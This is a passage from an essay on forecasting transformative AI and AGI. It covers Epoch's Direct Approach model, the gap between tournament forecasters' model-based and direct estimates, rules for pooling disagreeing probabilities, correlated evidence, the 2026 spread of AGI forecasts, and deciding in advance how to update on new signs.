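These errors justify expecting faster progress on benchmarks than the median expert does, but they are weaker evidence about transformation. Like Drexler's misses, they probably share a single cause, and they come from mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest.

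### From thirty years to seventy-four

All of these records cover much less than the 74 years to 2100, so any claim about accuracy over that period is an extrapolation. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, Tetlock's participants looked 25, and the people who forecast AI benchmarks looked only a few. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the participants' errors and projected that border forecasters would do no better than a constant answer of 50 percent shortly after 50 years, while nuclear specialists would still beat it at 100 years. But a constant 50 percent is easy to beat when most cases don't change. If 12 percent of countries change status every 25 years, about 32 percent will have done so after 75 years, and someone who knew only that rate would score 0.22, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50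 percent. A specialist could therefore beat 0.25 with hardly any knowledge of particular countries.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* suggests that long-range answers from tournaments are closer to opinion polls than to forecasts, which is a reasonable warning about how much they can prove. A good short-range record does not solve this problem, because in the 2022 tournament the institute found hardly any relation between people's accuracy on the early questions and how much long-run risk they saw.

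The poor record of long-range forecasting is a reason to stay closer to the prior, whichever direction the other evidence points, though people often take it as a reason to give transformative technology a low probability. A forecaster who is 98 percent sure claims the same amount of foresight whether she predicts that a technology will arrive this century or that it won't. Suppose a forecaster starts from 20 percent, and her reading of trends and paths has a likelihood ratio of 16, which would take her to 80 percent. If she decides that such readings are only half as informative at this distance, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the ratio drops to 4 and her probability to 50 percent. A sceptic who starts from the same 20 percent and finds equally strong evidence against arrival would reach 1.5 percent, and the same correction would raise that to about 6 percent.

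No study shows that half is the right discount. Tetlock's results suggest that the discount should vary by subject, since forecasters kept most of their advantage over the average-rate rule on nuclear weapons but lost most of it on borders. A forecaster should probably discount evidence about a technical limit she can calculate less than evidence about how governments will react in 2070.

A forecaster can also check her forecast before 2100. New Space Economy recommends attaching measurable signs to a long-range forecast at intervals of a few years. The arrival of the technology is a poor sign to choose because its absence in the early years is weak evidence. If she gives it a 50 percent chance by 2100 at a constant yearly rate, its absence at the end of 2035 should lower her estimate only to about 46 percent. She would learn more by writing down probabilities now for signs that should appear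 much earlier if she is right, such as AI systems completing week-long research projects unaided by 2030.

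## Combining estimates that disagree

Different methods can lead the same person to very different probabilities without her noticing. This happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, which had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of them forecast how fast spending on AI and the efficiency of its algorithms would grow. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, put their answers into the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's forecasting model. The superforecasters' figures produced a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75 percent when the Institute asked them directly. For the experts, the two figures were 65 and 16 percent.

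One paragraph of Hadshar's post gives the model's figures as 35 and 46 percent instead. The higher figures are probably right, because they appear in the post's tables and because a second run, limited to people who answered both sets of questions, gave 54 and 64 percent.

### How the Direct Approach works

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed the method. A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its average error falls in a regular way as developers make the model larger and train it on more text:

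L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the error, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the constants *A*, *B*, α and β from existing models. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is not fully predictable.

As *L* gets closer to *E*, a judge has to read more of the model's output to tell it from a human expert's writing. Halving the difference between *L* and *E* roughly doubles how much the judge has to read. The main assumption is that a system whose text passes for an expert's over the length of a scientific paper could do scientific research. Working backwards from that length gives the computation needed to train such a system.

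Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* compares this requirement with the largest training run developers could afford each year, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. Like Cotra's biological anchors, it counts transformative AI as having arrived once developers can afford a large enough run.

Sempere's *Direct Approach review* describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the computation needed. The forecast holds only if the formula keeps working for much larger systems. The actual requirement could be lower because AI might transform the world without imitating experts this well, and Epoch lowered the requirement somewhat to allow for that. Epoch also warns that the model's output is not its researchers' considered view of when transformative AI will arrive.

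### Why the model and the direct answers differ

The table shows Hadshar's inputs to the model, the model's outputs, and participants' answers to a survey at the end of the tournament. The ranges are 80 percent intervals for Epoch and the equivalent of 90 percent intervals for the participants.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
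| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Model: transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Model: transformative AI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Direct answer: AGI by 2070 | – | 13% | 25% |
| Direct answer: growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |
| Direct answer: growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | – | 3% | 10% |

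Hadshar thinks it very likely that the participants would have distrusted the model. The tournament had no question about how much computation transformative AI needs, so Hadshar kept Epoch's estimate, which is based partly on a poll of Epoch's own staff. The 53 percent is therefore only partly the superforecasters' own figure.

But distrust alone would have to be severe to explain the gap. Suppose a superforecaster thinks that transformative AI by 2070 has a 53 percent chance if the model is sound and no chance if it isn't. Her overall forecast would be 3.75 percent only if she gave the model a 7 percent chance of being sound. The same calculation gives 25 percent for the experts. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* repeated the test with Cotra's model and got about 35 percent by 2070, so the superforecasters would have to give that model at most an 11 percent chance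 of being sound. People who doubted both models this much would probably be rejecting the models' shared assumption that enough computation will produce the ability.

Different definitions explain a large part of the gap. Epoch's model is about a change as large as the industrial revolution. The survey defined transformative AI much more strictly, as world output in some year exceeding that of every earlier year by more than 15 percent. It also asked about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world comparably. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13 percent probability by 2070, which is about a quarter of the model's 53 percent and about three and a half times their probability for 15 percent growth.

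The second reduction suggests that the model leaves out steps such as adoption and economic bottlenecks. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this about a 20 percent chance by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100, so the 3 percent chance they gave very fast growth by 2100 must mostly reflect doubts about growth rather than about AGI.

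Some answers were inconsistent. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, yet both groups gave 15 percent growth a lower probability by 2100 than by 2070. If the same people had answered both questions, and each had answered consistently, the median for 2100 could not have been lower. The experts also gave 15 percent growth by 2100 a probability of 10 percent in the survey, after giving it 17 percent in the main tournament. Among superforecasters, 26 percent thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, but 38 percent agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

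Inconsistency on this scale could change an answer by a factor of nearly two, but the superforecasters' two figures differ by a factor of 14. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions, the missing steps and doubt that computation is enough. More accurate inputs would have raised the model's figure and widened the gap, because the superforecasters' inputs were too cautious. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by Epoch's estimate OpenAI had spent more than that on GPT-4 before the tournament closed.

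### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The simplest way to combine 53 and 3.75 percent is to average them, which gives 28 percent. Another common rule averages the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds are 0.12 for 53 percent and −3.25 for 3.75 percent. Their average is −1.56, which converts back to 17 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the same result:

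pooled odds = √(1.13 × 0.039) = 0.21, or about 1 to 5

Averaging probabilities is right when one of the two sources is sound, the other is worthless, and the forecaster can't tell which. Her probability is then

P = w × 0.53 + (1 − w) × 0.0375

where *w* is her credence that the model is the sound one. With *w* at one half this is the simple average, and with *w* at 20 percent it is 14 percent.

Averaging log-odds makes more sense when both sources are competent but read the evidence imperfectly. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. If one source overrates the evidence by a factor of three and the other underrates it by a factor of three, averaging their log-odds cancels the errors, but averaging their probabilities does not.

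With a simple average, the result also depends on whether the forecaster updates on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose she learns something with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of arrival. If she updates each source's estimate first, 53 percent becomes 77 and 3.75 percent becomes 10, and their average is 44 percent. If she averages first and then updates the resulting 28 percent, she gets 54 percent. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result in either order.

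The simple average is wrong here only because the forecaster kept the weights equal. The source that gave arrival a 53 percent chance also gave the news a higher probability than the other source did, so its weight should rise from 50 to 66 percent. With the new weights, the result is 54 percent whether she averages before or after updating on the news. A forecaster who averages probabilities therefore has to keep revising the weight she gives each source.

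The choice of rule matters most when one estimate is far from the others. If nine people say 0.1 percent and a tenth says 50 percent, the simple average is 5 percent, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.2 percent. The higher figure is better if the tenth person may know something the others don't, and the lower one if she was careless. A weakness of averaging log-odds is that a single answer of zero makes the combined estimate zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

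### Weighing a model against judgement

Both 28 and 17 percent are poor estimates because they average answers to different questions. The forecaster should first convert the model's figure to the event the superforecasters were asked about. Suppose she sees a 30 percent chance of 15 percent growth by 2070 if transformative AI in Epoch's sense arrives by then. The model's 53 percent becomes 16 percent. Combining that with 3.75 percent gives 10 percent by simple averaging and 8 percent by log-odds. Matching the definitions lowers the simple average from 28 to 10 percent, while switching to log-odds without matching them lowers the estimate only to 17 percent.

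She then has to decide how much weight to give the model. A model makes its assumptions explicit, so she can find the ones she disagrees with, whereas a panel can consider things that nobody has managed to model. Neither has a track record on this question. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but that there is no empirical basis for deciding which expertise should count for more. The superforecasters later underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise their direct answer somewhat, though those errors concerned test scores rather than growth.

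Models can also be less stable than they look. By early 2024, Epoch had changed several of its model's default inputs and fixed a bug that made the computation requirement far too low in a small share of simulations, and the model's median date had moved from 2036 to 2029. Epoch fixed the bug three days after Hadshar's post appeared, so the bug may have slightly affected the 53 percent figure as well.

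When a forecaster disagrees with part of a model, correcting that part is usually better than averaging the model's output with a guess. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argued for a 47 percent chance of transformative AI before 2043. Its author explained in a discussion of the paper that he did not use the Direct Approach's distribution unchanged. Because that distribution describes an upper bound, he lowered the requirement by a few orders of magnitude, to about 10^32 operations, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000. Readers can dispute that adjustment much more easily than a bare statement that he gave the model half weight.

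The forecaster also needs to know whether the people giving a judgement had already considered the model. The superforecasters could not have considered the Direct Approach, which Epoch published after the tournament closed, but Cotra's report had been out for two years. If participants had read it and given it little weight, averaging its output with their answer would count the report twice.

### When agreement is not independent

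Several methods that agree can look like strong confirmation, but this depends on how their errors are related. Suppose there are *n* estimates with errors of about the same size, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two. Their average is then only as accurate as this number of independent estimates:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent estimates. Adding more equally correlated estimates can never raise that number above 1.7.

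Errors in AI forecasts are probably highly correlated. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model of AI progress and Epoch's GATE model use the same method as Cotra's earlier biological anchors. All three would be wrong if the amount of computation they assume is enough for AGI turned out not to produce it.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computation models, which they call independent. But the same report warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. This warning is more convincing than the claim of independence, because the people who answer surveys and bet in markets read about the models, and everyone reacts to the same new AI systems. The shared shift is good evidence that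 AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected, but much weaker evidence for any particular date.

Grouping related methods before averaging reduces the extra weight they get from being numerous. Suppose three computation models give 60, 65 and 70 percent, a panel of experts gives 20 percent, and an estimate from economic history gives 10 percent. The simple average of all five is 45 percent. If the forecaster first averages the three models and then weights the three kinds of evidence equally, she gets 32 percent. She may still give the models more than a third of the weight if she has good reasons other than how many there are.

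When sources have separate evidence, averaging their estimates is too cautious. Suppose two people start from a prior of 20 percent, study entirely different evidence, and each arrive at 50 percent. Each must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Combined, the two ratios give 16, which raises the prior to 80 percent, whereas averaging their answers gives 50 percent. If both had read the same report, 50 percent would be correct. Asking people for their reasons as well as their numbers can help show how much their evidence overlaps.

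### The spread at the end of 2026

Forecasts of AGI still differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its standing panel's answers from April and May. The panelists forecast whether most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

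Sarma and colleagues report that the median on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The site's list of questions on AGI showed October 2032 in July 2026. Its criteria are easier to meet than the panel's. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, and by November 2026 he had moved it back.

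| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute's experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The Institute's superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
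| Metaculus users | A general AI system by the site's criteria | July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | November 2026 | 2027 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80 percent likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives an overall probability of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the probability reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers.

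In the same survey, experts and superforecasters predicted how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance of level 9 or above, and superforecasters 31.5 percent. Agriculture is one of the two standards for transformative technology, so this is probably the closest any recent panel has come to forecasting transformation itself.

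In 2022, the tournament's participants thought AGI much more likely than a transformation. The 2026 panel reverses that order, giving about a 35 percent chance of an effect on the scale of agriculture by 2040 and only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Both results can be reasonable, because the demanding definition in 2022 was the one for transformation, which meant 15 percent growth, and in 2026 it is the one for AGI. Averages also tend to exceed medians when a few people give high answers. A forecaster who combined the two surveys without reading the questions would miss these differences.

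80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had moved their estimates earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. But the groups disagree much less about 2100 than about 2030. Most of the dates in the table fall well before the end of the century. The remaining disagreement is about whether AGI would lead to a transformation.

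### Whether such a future deserves a single probability

Some people think the forecaster should not combine these numbers, because nobody knows enough to give a probability for such a distant event. *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) collects several versions of this view. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner at the oil company Shell, gave three reasons for leaving probabilities out. Planners want their scenarios to seem about equally plausible, so that clients dismiss none of them. Any detailed story has almost no chance of coming true exactly. People also seize on numbers and overlook the more important argument. The second reason does not apply to a broad event such as arrival by 2100, which covers many detailed stories.

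Climate scientists had a similar dispute in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C over the century, based on scenarios it called equally sound. The climatologist Stephen Schneider and others objected that without probabilities, readers would choose scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Members of the panel replied that no method of assigning probabilities a century ahead had enough support to pass its review. Two other groups then estimated 90 percent ranges of 1.1 to 4.5 °C and 1.7 to 4.9 °C. Both considered the upper end of the panel's range very unlikely, which readers could not have known from the range alone.

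Derbyshire and Aven (2025), as summarised by Derbyshire and colleagues, accept probabilities but object to giving them alone. They want every probability to come with an assessment of the strength of knowledge behind it, including what the analyst might not know. This is good advice. One good research paper could move a 50 percent credence in transformative AI by 2100 a long way, but it would not change a 50 percent credence that a fair coin lands heads. A forecaster can convey the strength of her knowledge by saying how far she expects her estimate to move in the next few years.

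Ha-Duong proposes replacing the probability with a degree of possibility, a number from 0 to 1 that sets an upper limit on the probability. If arrival by 2100 has a possibility of 0.4, its probability could be anything from 0 to 40 percent. A set of futures is only as possible as its most possible member, so listing more stories doesn't by itself raise the total, which avoids the problem that unpacking causes with probabilities.

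The drawback of degrees of possibility is that at least one future must have a possibility of exactly 1, so the probability of either arrival or non-arrival has no upper limit below 100 percent. If arrival has a possibility of 1 and non-arrival 0.7, the probability of arrival lies between 30 and 100 percent. A forecaster can express "at most 40 percent" or "at least 30 percent", but never "between 30 and 40 percent". The method therefore suits forecasters whose evidence supports only a lower or only an upper limit, because those with evidence for both would have to discard some of it.

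Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of AGI mainly for structuring scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and governments could do the same for AI. They point out that an official can't learn from a 20 percent forecast whether any action would change that probability, so they want more forecasts of what would happen under different policies. They recommend starting with measures that help in every scenario, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems.

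Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $10 billion of damage if a technology arrives and would be useless otherwise. If only money matters, the spending is worthwhile when the probability of arrival is above 10 percent. An official who refuses to spend the money is acting as if the probability were below 10 percent, even if she never writes down a number.

But the official only has to know whether the probability is above or below 10 percent, so a range is often enough. In the tournament example, the forecaster converted the model's figure by assuming that transformative AI had a 30 percent chance of leading to 15 percent growth. If she considers anything from 30 to 60 percent reasonable and tries both averaging rules, her results run from 8 to 18 percent. A measure that is worth taking above 5 percent is worth taking anywhere in that range. The range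 doesn't settle whether to take a measure that needs 10 percent, so she should try to narrow it before deciding, if there is time.

A range of this kind shows how much the answer depends on choices the analyst could defend, but the truth may lie outside it. If the decision can't wait, she still has to choose a number within the range, and the pooled estimate is a reasonable default.

### Deciding in advance how to update

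Forecasts of AI go out of date quickly. *Takeoff speeds update* reran Davidson's later model with new data. The original assumed that effective computation, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch's newer figures implied about 12-fold. With this and one other change, the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2030, or 2035 in a cautious version. Rerunning a model is mechanical, but forecasters still have to decide how much the new output should change their own estimates.

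A forecaster will judge new evidence more fairly if she decides beforehand what it would mean. Otherwise she can explain away almost any result. Sarma and colleagues recommend naming such evidence in advance, for example AI systems completing software projects of several weeks unaided, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They say that either would require revising the assumptions behind later dates, but they don't say by how much.

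The table shows how much each of four signs would change a 50 percent credence in transformative AI by 2100. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

| Sign by the end of 2030 | Chance if it arrives by 2100 | Chance if not | Credence if the sign appears | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes most month-long software projects unaided | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
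| Outside auditors find AI doing over half of AI research at a leading company | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| World output exceeds its previous peak by over 6% in one year | 15% | 2% | 88% | 46% |
| Spending on AI falls by half and stays there for two years | 15% | 35% | 30% | 57% |

Very fast growth would be nearly decisive evidence, but its absence by 2030 would mean little because hardly anyone expects it so soon. The software projects would be more informative if they failed to appear than if they succeeded.

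In each row, the average of her two possible new credences, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her current credence. In the first row, the sign has a 65 percent chance of appearing overall, and 65 percent of 62 plus 35 percent of 29 is about 50, her current credence. If every outcome she can think of would raise her credence, she has made a mistake. She also shouldn't treat the first two rows as independent evidence, because AI that could complete month-long software projects would probably be doing much of the research too.

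A forecaster should write down who will judge each sign that would change her estimate, and by what test. For example, in the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Institute's panel expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result in the range the panel had forecast, so anyone who had committed to an update could have made it in May.

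A long series of changes in one direction may be a sign that forecasters are reacting too slowly to evidence. If a forecaster expects to raise her estimate next year, she already has a reason to raise it now, so the direction of well-judged changes should be hard to predict. Metaculus's median forecast date moved nearly four decades earlier in about six years, which suggests that its users may have reacted too slowly to each new result. The shift doesn't prove this, because a technology that really is about to arrive will produce repeated encouraging surprises, even for people who respond to each one correctly.
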